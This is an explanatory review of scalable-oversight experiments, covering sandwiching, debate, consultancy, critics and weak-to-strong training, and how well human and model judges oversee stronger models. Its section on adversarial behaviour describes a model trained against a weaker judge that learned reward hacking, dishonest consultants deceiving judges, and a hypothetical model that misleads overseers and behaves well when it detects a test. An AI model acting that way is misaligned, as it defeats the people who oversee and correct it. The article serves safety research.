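# Experiments that test scalable oversight: capability gaps, model independence and adversarial behaviour

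## What an oversight experiment measures

Scalable oversight is the field of AI safety research on supervising AI models that are more capable than their supervisor. The supervisor, or overseer, may be a person or a weaker AI model. It checks the answers of the stronger, supervised model, or grades them so that a developer can train on the grades. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

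Companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This depends on raters who can tell true answers from false ones. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue that if raters can't, training produces models that sound truthful whether or not they are. Researchers have proposed and tested several ways to help overseers judge these outputs, with uneven results. Debate is the most studied. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) find that it helped in some earlier experiments and not in others, and warn that differences in task, judge and rules make the experiments hard to compare.

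### The missing answer key

To score an overseer, experimenters need ground truth: correct answers that they hold and the overseer does not see. If a model writes a research plan that no living expert can assess, and an overseer using some new method approves it, nobody knows whether the overseer was right. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) points out that there will be no ground truth for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate. Where ground truth does exist, scalable oversight looks unnecessary, because *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) notes that a developer who has the right answers can simply train on them.

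Researchers therefore test oversight at a smaller scale, on tasks where someone knows the correct answers and withholds them from the overseer. The standard design is sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues worked out in detail. It has three parties. The non-expert participants understand the task but lack the skill or knowledge to do it reliably. The model has most of that skill and knowledge but does not apply it reliably. The expert evaluators can do the task well but take no part until the end.

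In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book. They may question the model, retrain it or check its answers against each other. When they believe they have succeeded, medical experts grade the result. If the grade is poor, the researchers change the method and start again. They want a method reliable enough to work the first time, with no experts to grade it.

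Most experiments use a cheaper version of this design. Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first sandwiching experiment on exam and reading questions, replaced the experts with the published answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also replaced the human participants with weaker language models to save money and time. Replacing the participants is risky because weak models may not respond to help as people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference between human and model judges in debate.

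Some tasks have no published answers that experimenters can use for scoring. For code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, got around this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to record each one. The experimenters therefore knew at least one fault that a good reviewer should find. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe than the ones people had caught in ordinary use, so a high score on them does not necessarily mean a high score on a model's own mistakes.

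### Five protocols

A protocol is the set of rules by which overseer and models exchange information and reach a verdict.

Debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is a zero-sum game in which two models argue before an overseer, called the judge. Each model states an answer to the question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and one of its examples shows how a weak judge might then settle a question far beyond its own abilities. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks out a false part, and they continue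 until the range contains a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. Few arguments in ordinary language can be divided this cleanly, and Irving and colleagues treat whether their claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Experimenters usually simplify the game by picking questions with two possible answers and assigning one to each debater.

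Assigned consultancy uses one debater instead of two. This model, the consultant, argues for an answer that the experimenters give it, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues devised this as a baseline for debate. They wanted a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater faces an expert who may be lying, and they wanted the judge to start from the same even odds as in a two-sided debate. A judge who believes every consultant scores 50%.

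In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose itself. Fabien Roger set out the idea in *Open consultancy* (2024). It is closer to ordinary use, since a chatbot normally defends its own answer. It also means that a judge who believes everything the model says scores as well as the model does, which may be very well. Researchers disagree about which form of consultancy should be the baseline that debate has to beat.

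A critic comments on an answer that already exists, and the overseer reads both. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In the code experiment, McAleese and colleagues found that critic models caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that were not there. A critic told to find fault will object to good and bad answers alike, so the overseer learns little from an objection alone. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree with the answer, so the overseer can learn from its verdict either way.

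In weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues had a weak model label a set of examples, with some mistakes, and then trained a strong model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on ground truth to serve as a ceiling. They measured success by how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and that ceiling the strong student closed. The method involves no argument, and the overseer gets no help. The approach depends on the student already having the relevant knowledge, and on flawed labels being enough to draw it out without also teaching the student the flaws.

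### What varies between experiments

Two oversight experiments can use the same protocol and still test quite different things, depending on how much more capable the supervised model is than the overseer, whether the two make the same mistakes, and whether the model is trying to mislead the overseer.

The capability gap is the difference in skill between the supervised model and the overseer. Nobody has a general measure of skill, so researchers use proxies. Elasky and colleagues compared the models' benchmark scores on the same coding or logic problems, which each model solved alone. Burns and colleagues used model size, and their models' pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. With human overseers, an experimenter can pick people who lack expertise, as in the medical example, or limit their time. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for questions about a story that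 takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge.

These stand-ins are not interchangeable. Hiding a text creates an information gap. The judge may be as capable as the debaters and lack only the story, in which case one well-chosen quotation can settle the matter. A quotation doesn't help in the same way when the judge can't follow the mathematics. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that experiments should include gaps in reasoning and knowledge as well as hidden texts. Benchmark scores are also imperfect because they usually measure how well a model solves problems, while an overseer's job is to check solutions. The gap can also change during training. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the supervised model began slightly worse than its judge at mathematics and overtook it after a little training.

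Independence depends on how much the overseer's errors overlap with the model's. Errors that coincide more often than chance predicts are correlated. Suppose the overseer and the model each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the overseer will also be wrong on one in five of the model's mistakes and has a chance of catching the other four. If they get the same questions wrong, the overseer may catch none. Their separate scores would not show this difference, because each would score 80% in both cases.

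Independence is lowest when one model plays both roles. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to answer and to criticise, so that any information it had about flaws in its answers would also be available when it criticised them. But a flaw the model can't detect in one role is likely to go undetected in the other. Two models from the same developer are slightly more independent, and all five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested were of this kind. Models from different developers should be more independent still, though they may have been trained on much of the same text. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues had models from Google's Gemini family argue before judges that included other Google models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When they instead had Gemini models judge various debaters, the judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability suggested. Kenton and colleagues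 speculated that the judges favoured text from their own model family.

Adversarial behaviour comes in four degrees. In the mildest, the model argues for a false answer because experimenters prompted it to. It may argue unconvincingly. Kenton and colleagues caution that the models in their 2024 study had been trained for honesty, which may have handicapped the one defending the false answer.

A model prompted to win is a tougher opponent. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues told their debaters and consultants to persuade the judge, generated up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The model doesn't learn from this, but it does learn when developers train it against the overseer, using each verdict as a reward. Over many rounds, training reinforces whatever misleads the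 judge, even if nobody asked for deception. Kenton and colleagues observed this in 2026 in a model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts with no critic present. Its reward rose while the accuracy of its answers fell, an example of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better).

The last degree is a model that misleads the overseer in pursuit of an aim nobody gave it. This case worries people most, but experiments test it least directly. Such a model might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Researchers can prompt a model to imitate such a model, but then they have chosen the aim themselves and can read it in the prompt.

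### Accuracy, and what to compare it with

Oversight experiments usually measure judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match ground truth. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a protocol helped, because a judge who is right 80% of the time might have scored much lower, the same or higher without it.

An oversight experiment needs to compare the overseer's accuracy under the protocol with three baselines. The first is the overseer answering without help. Khan and colleagues tested this with a naive judge who saw only the question and the possible answers, and contrasted it with an expert judge who could read the whole text. The second is the model answering alone. If the model's own answers are more accurate than the judge's verdicts, the protocol is losing knowledge the model already had. The third is deference, where the overseer accepts the model's answer without checking it.

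In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, so a judge who always agrees, even without reading the argument, is exactly as accurate as the consultant. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, such a judge would have scored 88% on questions about a text, 84% on questions without one and 71% on questions involving images. In assigned consultancy, the consultant is assigned the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50% however good the consultant is.

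Even a result that beats all three can hide a failure. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a judge marks each answer right or wrong, first alone and then after hearing the model argue for it.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.64 |
| Judge after hearing the model | 78 | 4 | 82% | 0.60 |
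| Accepting everything | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0.44 |

With the model's arguments, the judge's accuracy rises by 12 points and exceeds that of both the model alone and a judge who accepts every answer. But the judge now catches only 4 of the 20 errors, down from 14. The arguments have mostly made the judge more willing to accept the model's answers, which raises accuracy when four in five of them are right.

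Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, shown in the last column, because plain accuracy rewards a judge who leans towards one verdict. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. Each score is twice the number of correct verdicts on that kind of answer, divided by that doubled number plus all the judge's errors. The judge alone makes 30 errors, so it scores 112/142, or 0.79, on right answers and 28/58, or 0.48, on wrong ones. After the arguments, the scores are 0.90 and 0.31, and their average is lower. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues in 2026 used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth on a scale from −1 to 1. In the invented example, it falls from 0.33 to 0.29.

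How much this matters depends on how the verdicts are used. Elasky and colleagues explain that if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. The judge in the table accepted 6 bad answers at the start and 16 at the end.

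## People checking a chatbot's answers to exam questions

The simplest way to oversee a chatbot is to question it before accepting its answer. Bowman and colleagues tested this in a 2022 sandwiching experiment, which gave people hard multiple-choice questions and let them use a chatbot however they liked. The model had 52 billion parameters and was trained with RLHF to be a helpful assistant. It was weak by 2026 standards and often made mistakes, but the experiment needed mistakes to measure how well people caught them.

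### A chat window and 100 questions

The experiment had two tasks, answering questions from MMLU and from QuALITY. MMLU is a benchmark of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Many of them need specialist knowledge that the model had learned in training and most people lack. QuALITY questions need only a careful reading of a story of about 5,000 words, but the five-minute limit left people too little time for that. The model received the whole story.

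Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied ten participants, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone. The interface did not pass the question to the model, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could also reset the conversation, which was useful because the model tended to stick to its mistakes. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not, and Bowman and colleagues list this as a limitation. They probably learned little from it, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first half of the questions and the second.

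| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model reasoning first, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points above the model's best score alone, and they improved on their own unaided scores by more than that. These figures exclude two participants, one who scored 84% on MMLU without help and one who scored 89% on QuALITY without help. Both did better than the model, so they could not stand in for non-experts. Excluding them was reasonable, but it made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

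Bowman and colleagues attributed the gain to how participants questioned the model, which got more out of it than asking directly did. On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions first, so that a confident wrong answer wouldn't sway them. Others presented each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, to see whether the replies agreed. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then searched the story for it.

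Cross-examination didn't always work. One question concerned a 1939 experiment on leadership styles, and the correct answer was that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work. The participant tried the true-or-false method with resets. In one reply the model said that laissez-faire leadership had produced the least work, and in the next that authoritarian leadership had been the least effective. These replies contradicted each other, but the participant chose democratic leadership, which the model had praised.

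Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. The four participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, and it was wrong on about a fifth of those.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

There is a less flattering explanation of the gain. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used the transcripts of the 2022 experiment to compare conversations that ended in right and wrong answers. On MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly 5.6. People who sent more than one message were less often right. The same pattern appeared in an unpublished replication with a stronger model. A shorter version of the paper, *Confirmation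 Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), adds that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

They suggest that part of the gain came from participants following a simple rule of answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Someone following this rule needs no conversation for the questions they know and a very short one for the others. The transcripts don't prove that participants did this, because people ask more when a question is hard and get hard questions wrong more often, whatever rule they follow. Also, 4.5 messages is a lot for someone who is only deferring.

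Still, the rule can produce a large gain without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, knows which ones those are, and accepts a model's answers on the rest. Suppose also that the model is right 60% of the time, both on the questions the person can answer and on those they can't. Out of 100 questions, the person gets 30 right and the model gets 42 of the other 70 right. Together they score 72%, which is 12 points higher than the model alone, but the person catches none of the model's 28 errors on those 70 questions.

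The gain equals the share of answers the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate, here 0.30 × 0.40. If the model is right 95% of the time, the gain falls to 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5 points. The person still corrects 30% of the model's errors, but there are fewer errors to correct. Both calculations assume that the model's errors are spread evenly across the questions. If the model instead knows everything the person knows, all its errors fall on questions where the person defers, so the person corrects none of them and the gain is zero. A more capable model is likely to be closer to this case.

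The rule fits the 2022 figures for MMLU surprisingly well. If participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options, they must have known about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. Deferring on the rest to a model that was right 57.2% of the time would raise their score to 75.6%, and they actually scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because people have partial knowledge, they misjudge what they know, and questions that are easy for them are often easy for a model too. But a gain of this size clearly doesn't require cross-examining the model.

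The case is weaker for QuALITY. The same calculation gives 72%, compared with a measured 76.8%, though a five-point gap on 100 questions could be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on QuALITY. They point out that people who hadn't had time to read the story could seldom have known the answer, so the rule would have helped little. Checking quotations against the text could still plausibly explain at least some of the gain.

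### The same kind of test with a stronger model

If the rule explains much of the gain, the gain should shrink as models improve. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran a much larger test in *ChatBench*, with 650 online workers and 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios. Some participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o and others used the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

Whether a person working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone depended on how the experimenters tested the model. On high-school mathematics, people scored 41% alone and 70% to 73% with GPT-4o's help. GPT-4o alone scored about 50% when it had to reply with a single letter and 85% when it could write out its answer. When it could write freely, it beat the pair on every subject except moral scenarios, where the difference was not significant. The 2022 result is less open to the objection that the pair won only because the model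 couldn't write out its reasoning, since the pair in that experiment also beat a model that reasoned before answering.

Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own but that a user and GPT-4o got wrong together. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations, so most of these losses can't be explained by people rejecting good advice. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the user had left out part of the problem. So a person can make a model less accurate even before they start checking its answers.

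Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the ChatBench data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16. People also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone, which deference by itself would not explain. But the 71% they give for GPT-4o's solo accuracy is its average across the ChatBench questions when it could reply only with a letter. When it could reply in free text, it averaged about 87%, well above the roughly 78% that people reached with its help. GPT-4o may therefore have been able to solve some of the questions they count as beyond it, if allowed to write out its answer. Their finding for Llama is harder to dismiss, because people using it often did at least as well as Llama did alone with free text.

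Deferring can also take some skill when people have more than one AI answer to choose from. In a question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses. The teams scored 81.7%, while people alone got slightly more than a third right and a randomly chosen AI a little over half. People were fairly good at recognising the better answer, even though they rarely came up with one themselves.

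### Questions that people could not answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with harder questions to see how people oversee a model when they know little about the subject themselves. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options, and the model's answer was right exactly 75% of the time.

In Study 1, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, one per topic. They gave a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The instructions described the methods that had seemed to work in 2022, such as resetting the conversation and asking about one fact at a time. Their first guesses were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. After the conversation they reached 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

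Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. Since participants scored 71% overall, they must also have missed roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, so their scepticism introduced more errors than it corrected.

In 20 of the 72 successes, the model changed its position and argued for the right option during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree. In 40 others, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that these methods would work on a model that deceives competently or one whose false beliefs are consistent.

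Half of the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each option, before their conversation. They finished at 73%, against 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly greater. When the model's own answer was wrong, people who had read the arguments were more accurate, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on questions the model had got right. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, the arguments are more useful than the average improvement suggests, because approving bad answers does more harm in training than rejecting good ones. However, people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers.

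Study 2 gave overseers much more time and a source of evidence outside the model. In it, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their estimate. Then they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and updated their estimate again. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

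This guidance did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, while accepting every answer would again have scored 75%. In the first wave of participants, the guidance made results slightly but significantly worse. It left people a little less confident in GPT-4's right answers and no more doubtful of its wrong ones. Experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

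A further ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. The best two reached 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. This difference is consistent with GPT-4's answers pulling both strong and weak researchers towards its own score, but ten people are too few to confirm that.

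### More research, more confidence

The most worrying result in Study 2 is that people leaned towards the twelve wrong answers after reading GPT-4's reasoning, and leaned further towards them after 20 minutes of research. This happened even in the second wave, where participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues relate this to automation bias and confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. An overseer who has heard that the model is usually right already leans towards its answer before looking for evidence.

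In their notes, many participants treated a failure to find anything against GPT-4's answer as support for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. That reasoning is sensible only if a search would probably have turned up the error, so it is poor in surgery or contract law, where a beginner may read the relevant page without seeing that it contradicts the answer. Others trusted GPT-4's conclusion more after confirming some of its individual claims, though a wrong answer can contain many true statements.

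Bias may not be the whole explanation. If research helped people to tell true answers from false ones, their confidence in GPT-4's false answers should have fallen on average, and it didn't. But this result comes from only twelve questions, and GPT-4 may have got them wrong because the available material is misleading, which would affect an unbiased reader too. People also moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't accepting everything blindly. A larger group researching the same twelve questions without seeing GPT-4's answers would help to separate the two explanations.

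An older experiment that Riedl and Weidmann also analysed gives further evidence that a fixed answer encourages deference. In it, 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply to it. The advice helped people when it was right, but on every question where it was wrong, people who had seen it did worse than people working alone.

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple forms of help on questions with two options, and they say they could conclude little from their null results about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They did not test debate over several turns. Expert judges, or questions that are easier to check, might produce less bias, and some participants may not have tried very hard. They recommend comparing any new protocol with open consultancy. When they wrote, they knew of no published experiment in which a protocol had beaten that baseline with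 human judges and a frontier model. They also suspect that hiding the model's answer won't always remove the bias, since an overseer can often guess it.

### Guiding the model before it starts

In all these experiments the overseer judges a claim that is already true or false. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies sandwiching to a different problem, in which a non-expert user wants a website but can describe it only in a sentence or two. The model has to write a full requirements document for a programmer or a coding model to work from. The danger is that the model writes a competent plan for a site the user didn't want.

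Before writing the plan, the model divides the job into a tree of small decisions and presents them to the user one at a time. The user picks or ranks options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know", and the model revises the remaining questions based on the answers. To create the ground truth, Zhou and colleagues took real websites and had a language model write a requirements document for each. The score is the share of requirements in this hidden document that the finished plan meets.

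With GPT-5 as the model, this method scored 0.67, compared with 0.50 for ordinary conversation and 0.48 for a coding tool that asked no questions. The gains over ordinary conversation were larger with Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Almost all the users were simulated. A second language model played the non-expert, guided by the hidden document, and a third graded the plans. When checked against human annotators, the simulated user gave the same answer about two-thirds of the time. Only one real person took part, on ten cases, and the scores rose with the number of questions answered.

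Users in this design are the authority on what they want, even if they know little about building websites, so a more capable model doesn't automatically make their contribution worthless. The participants in the law and surgery experiments had no such advantage. Users can still defer to the model, though. In one exchange with the real user, the model marked some of its options as recommended, and the user replied "recommended" to two of three questions. That does no harm if the recommendations are good, but someone who answers this way would find it hard to notice a model that was trying to steer them. The experiment did not include such a model.

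## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

People who questioned a single model about law or surgery had no one to supply the evidence the model left out. Debate adds a second model, which wins by producing that evidence. In most early tests of debate, two debaters read a story, and a judge who hadn't read it decided which of them was right about it.

Experimenters hid the story from the judge mostly for practical reasons. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) explains that repeatable tests with real experts and non-experts are hard to build. Hiding a story makes anyone a non-expert on it, and the experimenters still have the answers.

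### The rules

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. They kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader got right with unlimited time. They then dropped questions that one or two sentences of the story could answer, because a single quotation might have decided the debate. The stories are science fiction, so general knowledge hardly helps. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the wrong one that earlier readers had most often picked as tempting.

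The judge first reads the question and gives a probability for each answer, usually close to 50%. Both debaters then write an opening statement without seeing the other's. After that, the judge and the two debaters take turns. A debater's turn can run to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations that the software marks as genuine. An average story has about 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together can quote at most 1.8% of it in a round. The judge can stop after any round and submit a final probability.

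The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. One who reaches 90% on the correct answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25. Without the penalty for length, a judge could keep going until the debaters had quoted the whole story, which would leave no gap to study. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability on that debater's answer.

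The design depends on certified quotations. Khan and colleagues, who used a similar tool to certify quotations, point out that without it a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and the judge could not detect it. A debater can still quote a real passage misleadingly, but the opponent can then quote the lines around it.

### Human debaters and GPT-4

Kenton and colleagues recount two experiments on QuALITY from before 2023, with one and two turns of debate between people. The debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates and recruited stronger debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The participants took turns as debaters and judges, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

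Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of assigned consultancies with human consultants. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge had access to the same amount of material in both formats. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. The difference in accuracy was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months into the project and the mix of participants changed over that time.

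Consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Wrong verdicts in debates had different causes, and in 46% of them the honest debater had missed useful evidence in the story. Michael and colleagues found this encouraging because more skilful debaters should miss less, whereas more skilful consultants should hide more. However, they acknowledge that skill would also help dishonest debaters.

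When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was a weak debater, and about 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at defending falsehoods. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Because judges could usually spot its false arguments without an opponent's help, debate had little to add.

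### More persuasive models

Khan and colleagues got better performances from models in 2024. They used GPT-4 Turbo and selected its arguments for persuasiveness. Their debates lasted three rounds, with a 900-word limit for the whole transcript.

| Debaters or consultant | Judges | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | not measured |
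| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Much of debate's 22-point lead with model judges comes from the judge trusting consultants far too much. According to Michael, the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which limits its accuracy in assigned consultancy to about 60%. In 100 assigned consultancies, 50 consultants have the right answer. A judge who agrees with 90 of the 100 can at best accept all 50 right answers and reject 10 wrong ones, for 60 correct judgments. The 10-point lead with human judges is better evidence for debate, and it matches the lead in the 2023 experiment with human debaters.

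Khan and colleagues also tested how debaters' persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy. They created 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts each one produced and how it selected or revised them. The debaters competed in a tournament and were rated on how often they won, using the Elo system from chess. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher ratings. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate if that debater had a high rating. With consultants, however, selecting for persuasive arguments gave the most help to those with the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell.

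This is the most promising result in the study, because the selection used only a judge's approval and no correct answers. A developer could do the same on questions that nobody can answer. But the trend may not continue. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the trend is unclear among the strongest debaters, those at GPT-4's level. Kenton and colleagues found only a small rise in accuracy with stronger debaters, mostly on tasks with a hidden text.

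Other details of the 2024 results suggest that the debaters' arguments helped judges less than one might expect. Human judges who could ask the debaters questions were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. Adding rounds did not help model judges. Kenton and colleagues also point to a test by Khan's team in which accuracy rose when judges saw the quotations without the arguments. On this task, much of the debaters' contribution may be finding the relevant passages in a long story.

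### Nine tasks, most with nothing hidden

If debate helps mainly by showing the judge passages from a text it cannot read, it should help less when the judge can already see everything. Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three had a text that only the debaters could read. In the other six, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. These six covered exam questions, common misconceptions, formal logic, school mathematics, graduate-level science and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

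On the tasks with a hidden text, debate beat both assigned consultancy and the judge answering alone. The exception was the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it could read the text.

On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat assigned consultancy, but most of its advantage over the unaided judge disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

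The transcripts help to explain this. The researchers read 12 logic debates that the strongest judge had got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge did not recognise it.

An information gap is therefore a poor stand-in for a reasoning gap, though it is also a real problem. An overseer who has no time to read a large body of code or a stack of medical studies is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story. The story experiments suggest that debate can help this overseer if someone can verify the quotations. They are much weaker evidence that debate helps an overseer who reads all the code but doesn't understand it.

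The weak results are also limited evidence, because the judges were general-purpose models with no training in judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the models' training had prepared them better for answering questions directly. Telling the judges to reason step by step before the verdict either did not change their accuracy or reduced it. The researchers speculate that judges who did their own reasoning paid less attention to the debaters' better arguments.

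### Where the gain comes from

Even when the judge cannot read the story, a debate differs from an assigned consultancy in three ways. The judge hears a case for each answer instead of only one, can compare the two cases directly, and sees each debater respond to the other. Arnesen and colleagues tested two intermediate protocols to separate the effects of these differences.

Their debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which they trained to persuade a judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts from the experiments of Michael, Khan and their colleagues. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time. They tested the protocols on 433 questions.

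| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, in separate sessions, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Comparing single with ensembled consultancy isolates the benefit of having a case for each answer. Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two sessions corrects for too much trust in the consultant. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing a case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing a case for that one. In single consultancy, this judge sides with the consultant both times and scores 50%. In ensembled consultancy, the true answer gets 0.8 from the first session and 0.4 from the second, which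 average to 0.6, so the judge picks it. The judge is as gullible as before and has read the same arguments, but the average reflects the greater strength of the case for the true answer.

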